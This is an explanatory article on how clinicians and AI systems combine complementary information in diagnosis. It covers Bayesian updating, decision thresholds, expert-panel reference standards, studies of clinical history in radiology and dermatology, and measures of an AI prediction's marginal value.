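# How human-AI diagnostic teams use complementary clinical information

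## What clinicians and AI systems know about a patient, and how diagnoses are scored

Diagnosis means deciding which disease, if any, accounts for a patient's condition. In radiology, and increasingly in other parts of medicine, clinicians diagnose alongside AI systems that assess the same patient. The AI prediction is the system's output for a case, usually a probability that a disease or finding is present. The clinician and the system often have different evidence. Many imaging systems receive only the image, while the clinician also has the clinical history: the reason for the request, symptoms, vital signs, laboratory results and past records. Whether the pair diagnoses better than either would alone depends on what information each has that the other lacks, and on how well the clinician combines the two.

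*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an opacity on a chest X-ray, a pale patch where the lung should look dark, to show why an image may not be enough for a diagnosis. The patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, and a persistent cough in the patient's history supports it. If the patient has no cough, the same image is more likely to indicate cancer, because the patch could be blood.

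Blood tests help with the same question, since some markers rise with inflammation or bacterial infection. CheXpert, the AI algorithm in Agarwal and colleagues' study, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and outputs a probability for each of fourteen findings, without using the patient's history or vital signs. A high probability of an opacity is good evidence that the patch is real, but it would be the same whether or not the patient had a cough. The image, the cough, the blood test and the AI prediction are all signals, meaning pieces of evidence that bear on the diagnosis.

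### Updating a probability

Before the X-ray comes back, the patient already has some probability of pneumonia, which depends on how common the disease is among people with similar complaints. The film moves that probability up or down, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest in odds: the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of one third is odds of 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its frequency among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. Then:

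odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, describe a 35-year-old smoker with five days of fatigue, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness, fever and reduced breath sounds low in the right lung. They estimated her chance of pneumonia before any X-ray at 25–42%, based on the research literature. A positive X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 2.57, and a negative X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 0.33.

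If the patient's starting probability is one in three, her odds are 0.5. A positive film multiplies those odds by 2.57 to give 1.285, which is a probability of 56% (1.285 / 2.285). A negative film lowers the odds to 0.165, a probability of 14%. Across the whole range of starting probabilities, her probability is 46% to 65% after a positive film and 10% to 19% after a negative one.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Her log-odds start at −0.69, and the positive film adds 0.94, bringing them to 0.25, where zero would mean even odds. This scale makes it easier to study how much weight a clinician gives each signal, because each one contributes a separate term to the sum.

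The likelihood ratio for a second signal must be the one that holds among patients who already show the first. The ordinary ratio is correct if the two signals are independent among patients with the same disease status. A radiologist's reading and an AI prediction rarely are, because both come from the same film, so multiplying by the AI's ordinary ratio would count some of the evidence twice.

Clinicians do not do these calculations at the bedside, and their intuitive estimates can be very inaccurate. Morgan and colleagues gave the smoker's case to 553 primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training. The median estimate was 80% before the film, 95% after a positive film and 50% after a negative one. Most of the error came from the estimate made before the film. The answers implied likelihood ratios of 4.8 for a positive film, which is too high, and 0.3 for a negative film,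 which is correct. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul. Both studies used written scenarios, so they measured the probabilities clinicians state, and clinicians' decisions with patients may be better than those estimates suggest.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

The likelihood ratios of a yes-or-no test depend on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and for a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity.

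A test with high sensitivity and specificity can still mislead when a disease is rare. Morgan and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the chance of disease after a positive result, given a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would be positive for the one patient and about 50 healthy people.

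Htun, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting*, pooled thirteen studies of how well parts of the clinical history predict pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Four of their results show how differently signals can behave:

| Signal | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
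| Cough | 0.91 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| Temperature of 38 °C or more | 0.40 | 0.88 | 3.21 | 0.68 |
| C-reactive protein above 20 mg/l | 0.57 | 0.84 | 3.76 | 0.52 |
| Procalcitonin above 0.25 ng/ml | 0.16 | 0.98 | 7.61 | 0.86 |

Having a cough barely raises the odds of pneumonia, because so many people without pneumonia also cough, but not having one cuts the odds by almost two thirds. A high level of procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, is strong evidence of pneumonia, while a normal level means little. The figures for cough are uncertain, because most of the studies enrolled people because they were coughing, and Htun and colleagues think this exaggerates its diagnostic value. These ratios also can't simply be multiplied into the opacity case, because they measure how well each signal predicts what the X-ray will show. In this case the X-ray already shows an opacity, and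 the open question is what it consists of.

An AI prediction is a number between 0 and 1, so someone must choose a decision threshold, the probability above which to act. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is usually used to summarize how well a system or a clinician tells sick patients from healthy ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, halving every probability an AI system outputs would not change its AUC, but it would change who gets treated if the threshold stayed the same.

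Where the threshold belongs depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability of disease. Acting risks a false alarm, at an average cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Holding back risks a miss, at an average cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. That risk is odds of one to four, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the same trade-off for radiologists from their follow-up recommendations. The median radiologist treated a false positive as half as bad as a miss, which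 corresponds to a threshold at odds of one to two, or a probability of one third.

With that threshold, the smoker's treatment depends on her X-ray, which puts her probability of disease at either 56% or 14%. With a threshold of 10%, she would get antibiotics whatever the film showed, so it would be useless for that decision. (In the survey, 72.5% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics after a negative film.) A signal helps a decision only when it can move some patients across the threshold, and formal accounts of the value of information start from this principle.

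### Scoring without a certain answer

Calculating sensitivity, specificity and AUC requires knowing who has the disease, but often nobody does. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which can be seen only on imaging, in chest surgery or at autopsy.

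Even where a definitive test exists, patients get it because someone reading the first image was worried. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes this selective labels problem as one in which evaluation data come from the decision system researchers want to improve. If a radiologist misses a tumour and nobody follows it up, the record shows a healthy patient, and an AI system that flagged the tumour would be scored as raising a false alarm.

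In intensive care, the outcome needed to score a prediction is sometimes unknowable. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether the brain would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another fatal event came first. Researchers have often counted such deaths as failures to recover, but a model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw or limit support. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient of the chance of recovery under continued treatment, and treated them as informed beliefs rather than the truth.

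Diagnosis codes in medical records have a milder form of the defect. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. When each model picked the 10% of people at highest risk for testing, those trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia.

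The usual solution is to convene a panel of experts and use their pooled opinion as the standard for scoring everyone else's diagnoses. Panel methods vary considerably. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used panels and found that nearly half of those reporting panel size had only two members. In 83% of the studies, key information about the panel's methods was incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of every finding on chest X-rays from 324 patients, and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. Accuracy in such a study means agreement with the panel. That is a sensible target, since most patients would do better with the pooled view of five specialists than with the view of one radiologist. However, an AI system that correctly detected something all five specialists missed would be scored as wrong.

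The information the expert panel sees also affects how diagnoses are scored. Agarwal and colleagues' experts had the clinical history, which makes it harder for an AI system that works from the image alone to score well. In *Accuracy of C-reactive protein, procalcitonin, serum amyloid A and neopterin*, a study of pneumonia in elderly patients, the experts had CT scans and knew how each illness turned out, which should make their diagnoses more accurate. But they had also seen the results of two of the tests under study, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, so the evaluation of those two tests is partly circular.

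### Clinician, AI, or both

Given a diagnostic standard, researchers can compare three ways of deciding a case: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the clinician with access to the AI's prediction. They mostly do so in reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret stored cases under controlled conditions. In the seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), the clinician first commits to a diagnosis, then sees the AI's, then gives a final answer, so a single session yields scores for all three. These studies are less realistic than clinical practice because no patient is waiting for the result.

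A human-AI team can succeed by beating the unaided clinician, or by beating both the clinician and the AI, which is called complementary performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property that depends on the errors of the human, the AI and the team on the same cases. If the AI is much stronger than the clinician, a team can outperform the clinician and still do worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

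Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a pattern similar to that trial's when they pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI on tasks of all kinds. Teams scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than unaided humans, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the human or AI did better alone. In an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, that shortfall was 0.23. The earlier analysis also found that teams outperformed their better member when that member was the human, but did worse than their better member when it was the AI.

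These averages call for some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis measured the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact also slightly inflates the benchmark. Still, the same deficit has now appeared in two almost entirely separate bodies of research.

In theory, a clinician who sees an AI's prediction should do at least as well as the better of the two would alone. The clinician still has all the evidence they had before, and could ignore the prediction where the AI is weak and adopt it where the AI is strong. Agarwal and colleagues show formally that a decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs never does worse, on average, for having the AI's information. In their data, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists'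 own readings reached 0.88.

Redundant evidence cannot explain why a team does worse than its better member. If the AI's evidence largely repeats the clinician's, it has little marginal value, in the terms of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), and the team should perform about as well as its better member. A team that does worse is not using evidence that one of its members already had.

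## How clinical history changes a clinician's reading without AI

Radiologists had to combine images with clinical history long before they had AI predictions to consider, and researchers have studied how well they do this since at least 1963. In the usual experiment, radiologists read the same images twice, once with the history and once without, weeks or months apart so that they forget the cases.

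*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed sixteen experiments of this type. Eleven compared AUCs, and the other five reported only sensitivity and specificity. Overall, readers were more accurate with the history, and no study found them significantly less accurate with it. In some studies sensitivity rose with no loss of specificity, which readers could not achieve just by calling more images abnormal. The benefit was smaller in the ten studies that used real histories than in the six that used plausible invented ones, perhaps because a history written for an experiment is more to the point than a real request form.

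*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed twenty studies, sixteen of which measured accuracy. The designs varied too much to calculate an average effect. In one of the more favourable studies, eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays of various kinds, and the history raised their mean AUC from 0.75 to 0.84. In another, four readers of head CT scans became 3.3% more accurate. Two studies found no change, including one in which five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays. The median quality score was only four out of nine, and just one study had a control group.

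Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney later reviewed 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance improved in fifteen, did not change significantly in six and fell in one. The three reviews probably share many of their older studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

How much clinical history helps is less certain than whether it helps. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which clinical information raised five experienced radiologists' accuracy from 77% to 80%, and suggests that people may overestimate the harm done by missing it. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read scans from 84 patients, most of whom had cancer. Their accuracy in detecting the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87% when they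 had clinical information.

### Three ways a history can change a reading

A patient's history can change how likely a disease is before the radiologist sees the image, as when a fever and a cough make pneumonia more likely. It can also affect where the radiologist looks, as when a patient has pain over one bone. And it can change how the radiologist interprets a finding. For example, a cough can make the radiologist more likely to read an opacity on a chest X-ray as pneumonia.

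If the history only changes the starting probability, someone else could combine it with the radiologist's reading afterwards, using a calculator. But if it helps the radiologist find a fracture, the radiologist needs it while still looking at the film.

A 1994 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, included in Castillo and colleagues' review, tested how the timing of clinical history affects accuracy. Nine readers interpreted 64 children's chest and abdominal X-rays under three conditions, with sessions four months apart. Their accuracy score was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when they received the history after viewing the film, and 0.745 when they received it before. The difference between the two lower scores was not statistically significant.

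If the history had only changed the starting probability, its timing should not have mattered, because adding two terms in either order gives the same sum. The result suggests that the history helped readers see things they would otherwise have missed. Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stick to a first impression even when new evidence should change it. Readers who had already made up their minds might have given the late history too little weight.

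If a suggested diagnosis merely lowers the threshold for calling something abnormal, a wrong suggestion should produce false alarms. In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), correct suggestions improved detection, while plausible but incorrect ones led to very few false positives. This favours the explanation that suggestions improve perception, but the study is weak evidence. Castillo and colleagues left it out of their synthesis because they considered its measurements unreliable and its account of cause and effect unclear.

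The best evidence that history helps radiologists look in the right place comes from imaging of injuries. In a 2014 experiment described in Castillo and colleagues' review, seven readers looked for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays, with or without a drawing that marked where it hurt. With the drawing, sensitivity rose from 67% to 73%, and readers took three seconds less per case. Specificity went from 93% to 94%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because specificity did not fall, a lower threshold for calling a fracture would not alone explain the higher sensitivity.

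Knowing where to look does not always help. Six readers did no better at detecting strokes on 45 head CT scans when they knew which side of the patient's body was weak, even though this indicates which half of the brain to search. The readers reread the scans after only 30 minutes, so they may have remembered them.

Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, used the clinical history to vary how much disease 33 radiologists expected to find in a set of chest X-rays. Radiologists who expected more disease were more likely to call a normal image abnormal. Castillo and colleagues caution that the expectations in this experiment were extreme and may not reflect ordinary practice.

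Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, studied how clinical history affects the features radiologists report. Four radiologists read children's chest X-rays labelled either "bronchiolitis", an infection of the small airways, or "well child". Half of the equivocal films had the wrong label. The radiologists reported more features of bronchiolitis on normal films when the label suggested the disease. If the label had only made them more confident in the diagnosis, they would have rated it higher but listed the same features. On equivocal films from children who did have bronchiolitis, the label did not significantly change the number of features they reported.

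### Which information helped in which task

Most studies gave readers the whole history at once, so they cannot show which part helped. A few of those in Castillo and colleagues' review added one kind of information at a time, or compared requests that did and did not contain it:

| Information | Task | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of pain, marked on a drawing | Detecting subtle foot fractures | 67% sensitivity | 73% sensitivity |
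| Exact site of injury | Diagnosing subtle limb fractures and dislocations | 72% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
| Question about the position of a feeding tube | Stating the tube's position in the report | 31% of reports | 95% of reports |
| Question about the arteries in the neck | Describing those arteries in an MRI report | 0% of reports | 100% of reports |
| Suspected stroke as the reason for the scan | Detecting stroke on CT | 38% sensitivity | 52% sensitivity |
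| Suspected stroke as the reason for the scan | Detecting stroke on MRI | about 95% sensitivity | about 95% sensitivity |

Knowing the site of pain helped radiologists find injuries that were hard to see. Asking a specific question instead changed what they wrote about. A radiologist can see a feeding tube and not mention it because nobody asked. The 31% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only thirteen requests.

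The stroke results suggest that a history matters more when the image is less informative. Early strokes are often hard to see on CT. They are much easier to see on MRI, where sensitivity was already so high that knowing the reason for the scan could add little. But the study was observational. It compared requests that mentioned stroke with requests that did not, and these came from different patients. Doctors may be more likely to write "stroke" when symptoms are severe, and severe strokes may also be easier to see.

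The evidence for abdominal CT is mixed. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites a study by Millet and colleagues in which a lack of clinical information did not reduce accuracy. In another study, included in a review by Castillo and colleagues, two radiologists reread 100 scans of patients with abdominal pain after seeing the patients' answers to a questionnaire about their symptoms, past surgery and the location of the pain. One radiologist found the cause of the pain in seven more cases, and the other in four more.

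None of the twenty studies tested laboratory results separately, which is a large gap in this research. Some readers may have seen these results as part of a full history. Htun and colleagues' figures show how well blood markers predict pneumonia, but not how much knowing those markers improves a radiologist's reading.

Earlier images have received more attention, but studies do not always find a benefit. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* used biopsies to check the imaging diagnoses of bone lesions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between patients who had already had another type of scan and those who had not, although some of the groups were small.

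In practice, radiologists often get less information than the readers in these experiments. When researchers compared 315 scan requests with the referring clinicians' notes, they judged that missing or conflicting information could have affected the interpretation in 43% of cases.

### Skin lesions

Dermatologists also combine images with facts about the patient. In *Man against machine reloaded*, Haenssle, Fink and colleagues asked 96 dermatologists to judge 100 skin lesions. The dermatologists first saw a dermoscopic image, a magnified view of the lesion's surface, and said whether the lesion was malignant or benign and whether they would treat it, follow it up or leave it alone. They answered again after seeing an ordinary close-up photograph and learning the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

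| Decision | Measure | Dermoscopic image only | With close-up and patient details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or benign | Sensitivity | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| Malignant or benign | Specificity | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| What to do about the lesion | Sensitivity | 89.0% | 94.1% |
| What to do about the lesion | Specificity | 80.7% | 80.4% |

Diagnostic sensitivity and specificity both rose, so the dermatologists were better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. A verdict of "malignant" now multiplied the odds of cancer by 5.1 (the likelihood ratio), up from 3.7. Beginners gained most, with their diagnostic accuracy rising from 73% to 81%, while that of experts rose from 84% to 89%.

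Some of this gain came from the second photograph rather than the patient details, and the study cannot separate the two. The dermatologists also saw the fuller version immediately after the first, so some may have improved just by thinking about the lesion again. In the same group's earlier study of 58 dermatologists, *Man against machine* (2018), the extra information raised specificity from 71.3% to 75.7%. Sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

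The extra information also narrowed the gap between the dermatologists and an AI system that saw only the dermoscopic image. When Haenssle and colleagues set the system's threshold to match the dermatologists' specificity in management decisions, its sensitivity was 95.0%. The dermatologists reached 89.0% with the dermoscopic image alone and 94.1% when they also had the extra information. A study that gave the dermatologists only the dermoscopic image would have found the AI clearly better, because it would have withheld information that dermatologists normally use.

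### When the history misleads

A suggestive clinical history can help a radiologist notice a subtle abnormality, but it can also lead them to report one that isn't there. In a small 1981 experiment described in Castillo and colleagues' review, readers saw seven chest X-rays with a total of eight subtle abnormalities. They detected 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it was suggestive. The history had suggested all nine false positives, so part of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for reporting abnormalities.

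Joann Elmore and colleagues found a similar effect in mammography, but no improvement. Ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women, 18 of whom had breast cancer. They read each woman's mammograms twice, five months apart, once with her history and once with only her age. Some histories were alerting, meaning they included a symptom such as a lump, or a family history of breast cancer. With an alerting history, the radiologists recommended more follow-up tests for women who did not have cancer, and with a history that contained no such warning, they recommended fewer for women who did.

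These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, because a lump does make cancer more likely, and a radiologist who responds to it correctly will sometimes order tests for a healthy woman. The history is worth having if it improves decisions overall. In this study it did not improve them, but it did not make the radiologists' diagnoses less accurate overall either. *Interpreting mammograms* (1996), the University of Washington's announcement of the study, nevertheless quotes Elmore as saying that radiologists are "much less accurate" when they know the history. The study included only 18 cancers, so it could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

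A false history can also change a radiologist's diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues showed the ten radiologists five of the cases a third time, with a deliberately misleading history. On average, four of the ten changed their previous diagnosis, though only one changed a recommendation about biopsy. Wrong information also reaches radiologists by accident. Castillo and colleagues' review includes a study of 50 CT examinations in which the request was wrong in five cases. Three of those five reports became less accurate once the radiologist had seen the request.

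A scan request can mislead without containing a false statement. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a request for a young patient with a lump in the abdomen and "probable Crohn's disease", an inflammatory disease of the bowel. The radiologist may then attribute a mass in the bowel to Crohn's and dismiss the possibility of cancer. The request combines a fact about the patient, the lump, with another doctor's conclusion, which may already take the lump into account.

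### Reading the image first

Elmore and colleagues proposed that radiologists examine the mammogram and form a preliminary opinion before reading the history. They would still get the history, since a lump it mentions may call for extra views of one part of the breast. Forming an opinion first would make an alarming history less likely to raise suspicion about a normal film and a reassuring one less likely to make them overlook a cancer.

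In Berbaum and colleagues' experiment with children's X-rays, the history improved accuracy only when readers had it before viewing the film. Castillo and colleagues conclude from this that referring doctors should provide good information at the start, rather than leaving radiologists to compare their findings with the patient's notes afterwards.

Neither study settles the matter. Elmore and colleagues proposed reading the mammogram first but did not test it. Berbaum and colleagues tested something close to it, but for a different purpose and on children's chest and abdominal X-rays. Those X-rays could show many kinds of abnormality, so a history could narrow the search considerably. In mammography, the radiologist searches the whole breast for signs of one disease, and a family history gives no clue about where to look.

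A radiologist could form an opinion from the film, read the history, and then search the film again. This would protect the first impression from bias and still let the history guide the second search. It would also take more time, and it would work only if the radiologist were willing to abandon the first opinion.

Advice to radiologists reflects the same tension. *Let us talk about mistakes* recommends forming one's own interpretation before reading earlier reports or looking at a computer's findings. It also recommends looking at all the available findings before making a diagnosis, to avoid anchoring. Radiologists could follow both recommendations by treating facts and opinions differently. They cannot get a patient's symptoms from the image, so there is good reason to know them early. Another reader's interpretation of the same image is more useful after the radiologist has formed an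 independent view.

### How studies can overstate the value of history

Even when readers score higher with the history, patients may not benefit. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* argues that a simple comparison can make the history look helpful when showing it to the reader has done harm. The referring doctor already has the history and will combine it with the radiologist's report.

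Suppose a patient's odds of disease are 0.2 before anyone considers the symptoms. The likelihood ratios are 3 for the history and 2.57 for the film, and the two are independent among patients with the same disease status. The correct odds are 0.2 × 3 × 2.57 = 1.54, or a probability of 61%.

If the radiologist uses the history to reach that figure, the report tends to be more accurate than one based on the film alone. But the radiologist has seen nothing new in the film, and the referring doctor could have done the same calculation. If the doctor counts the history again, the odds rise to 4.63, a probability of 82%. The paper therefore proposes comparing the history plus a reading made without it to the history plus a reading made with it. The history has helped the radiologist only if the second combination is more accurate.

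The diagnostic standard can create a separate bias if the experts who set it also use the clinical history. Suppose a panel labels 100 chest X-rays, 20 of which are ambiguous, and decides the ambiguous ones by whether the patient has a cough. A radiologist who knows the history does the same and agrees with the panel on all 20. A radiologist without the history guesses and agrees on about ten. The history seems to raise accuracy by ten percentage points. But if the cough gives the right answer in only 12 of the 20 cases, and guessing gives it in ten, the true gain is two points.

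*Validation of malaria-attributed deaths using verbal autopsy studies* describes a study of 264 deaths in which researchers compared cause-of-death diagnoses from small tissue samples with those from full autopsies. They used the autopsy diagnosis made with clinical data as the standard. Adding the same data to the tissue samples raised agreement with the standard by 11 percentage points, or 30 cases. But the clinical data had also changed the autopsy diagnosis in 20 cases. In those cases, a pathologist without the data could have agreed exactly with the autopsy findings and still have been wrong by the study's standard.

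Haenssle and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their study of skin lesions because they had tissue diagnoses for every malignant lesion and three quarters of the benign ones, and had followed the rest for at least two years. The stroke comparison is more vulnerable because its standard was the discharge diagnosis, which doctors base partly on the symptoms they write on the scan request. Agarwal and colleagues' panel of chest radiologists also had the clinical history, so part of any benefit from history in their experiment could reflect closer agreement with the panel rather than more correct diagnoses.

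## What makes two sources of information complementary

Clinical history and AI predictions can each improve a diagnosis, but the gain from using both is not necessarily the sum of the separate gains. An AI prediction may partly repeat evidence the clinician already has, and some evidence is useful only in combination with other evidence. Comparing these cases requires a measure of what one source adds to another.

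### The value of a signal

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures a signal by how much it can reduce the cost of errors. With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to treat everyone alike, and that policy has some average cost in misses and false alarms. With a signal S, the best policy varies with what S shows, and its average cost is usually lower. The value of the signal is the difference:

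v(S) = lowest average cost without S − lowest average cost with S

H stands for everything the clinician knows, including training and experience as well as observations of the patient. A stands for the AI prediction. Then v(H) is the value of the clinician's knowledge alone, v(A) is the value of the AI prediction alone, and v(A,H) is the value of having both. The marginal value of the AI given the clinician is:

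v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This can't be negative, because someone who makes the best use of the prediction can always ignore it. Real clinicians can do worse with the prediction than without it, for instance if it repeats evidence they already had and they treat it as new.

A very accurate AI system can have almost no marginal value. Suppose a system reads chest X-rays as well as an expert radiologist, using the same features. It would help a family doctor with no radiologist to consult a great deal, but it would add almost nothing for the expert, because its predictions would rely on features she had already seen.

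### Two flags for a rare disease

A signal that is worthless alone can also be valuable in combination with another. *A Bayesian Framework* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. They use different evidence, so their flags are independent among patients with the same disease status.

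Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. The odds start at 1 to 999, and one flag raises them to about 0.07, a probability of 6.5%. A second flag raises them to 4.9, a probability of 83.1%.

Suppose doctors treat only patients whose probability of disease is above 50%, which means they consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad. In a population of one million, 1,000 people have the disease. With no information, doctors treat nobody and miss all 1,000. With one party's flags, they should still treat nobody, because a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of disease, so v(H) and v(A) are both zero. With both parties' flags, they can treat everyone flagged by both, who are 490 people with the disease and about 100 without it. They then make about 610 errors (510 misses and 100 false alarms) instead of 1,000. The AI's marginal value is therefore about 390 errors avoided per million people,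 although its value alone is zero.

Now suppose the clinician and the AI both respond to the same feature of the same image, so that they always flag the same patients. Once the first flag appears, the second is certain whether or not the patient is sick, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. The AI is as accurate as before, but its marginal value is zero. Treating everyone with two flags would mean treating 9,990 healthy people to reach 700 sick ones.

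Partial dependence also makes a second flag much less informative. If the AI repeats half of the clinician's false alarms and 85% of her correct flags, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 among the patients she has flagged. When both flag a patient, the probability of disease is then only about 11%.

Neither party could tell these situations apart from its own record, because in all of them 6.5% of the patients it flags have the disease. If it reports that figure, its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the disease occurs. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will be less accurate than the worse of the two in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same party. The rule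 can still follow the other party when that party reports 0% or 100%, since a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain.

A good rule therefore depends on how often each party is right when the other makes a particular prediction. A hospital can learn this only from cases where it has both predictions and the outcome.

### Complements and substitutes

Two signals are informational complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and informational substitutes if they are worth less. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme example of each. In the example of complements, two experts each see a different coin flip, and the question is whether the flips differ. Either flip alone is useless, but together they reveal the answer. In the example of substitutes, both experts see the same flip and the question is how it landed, so the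 second expert adds nothing.

Whether signals are complements also depends on the decision, as *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows with a constructed example. The independent flags for the rare disease behave in the same way. Suppose the disease is so dangerous that doctors treat anyone whose probability is above 1%, which makes a miss as bad as 99 false alarms. One flag is now enough to justify treatment. The table gives the value of the flags per million people, counted in false alarms avoided:

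| Treatment threshold | Value of one party's flags | Value of both parties' flags | Marginal value of the second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 390 | 390 |
| 1% | 59,310 | 70,210 | 10,900 |

The clinician and the AI are complements at the 50% threshold but substitutes at the 1% threshold, where the second party adds less than a fifth of what the first does. Their evidence is the same at both thresholds, so a hospital needs to specify the decision when it asks whether an AI system complements its doctors.

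### How much of the AI's evidence is new

*A Bayesian Framework* also offers a simple model of overlap. It treats the available evidence as a large pool of small cues, each an equally noisy and independent indication of the patient's true state. The clinician averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The overlap coefficient is:

λ = number of the AI's cues that the clinician already has / total number of the AI's cues

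The strength of a signal in this model is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. More cues mean higher precision. If the clinician's precision is τ_H and the AI's is τ_A, the precision of what the AI adds is:

remaining precision = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Suppose the clinician has a precision of 2 and the AI has a precision of 1. With no overlap, the formula gives 1, so all of the AI's precision is useful. With an overlap of 0.5, it gives 0.25 / (1 − 0.125), or about 0.29.

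That fall is steeper than the overlap alone might suggest because the AI combines old and new cues into one number. Half of its cues are still new, and by themselves they would have a precision of 0.5, but a clinician who can compare that number only with her own overall impression can't separate them exactly. In this model, an AI system that showed its new evidence separately would be more useful than one that gave only a total.

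The next table adds the marginal value, assuming a prior with a precision of 1 and a loss equal to the squared error.

| Overlap | Remaining precision of the AI | Marginal value of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Used alone, the AI would have a value of 0.5. Even with no overlap, it is worth only a sixth as much to this clinician as to someone with no other information, because she has already removed most of the uncertainty.

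Radiologists and AI can use different information from the same image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms from 720 examinations to varying degrees and gave them to ten radiologists and to AI systems. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring made the AI less accurate but had no effect on the radiologists, so the AI must have been using fine detail that the radiologists did not use. Much of this detail lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. For tiny calcium deposits, blurring made both less accurate, which does not show whether they used the same features.

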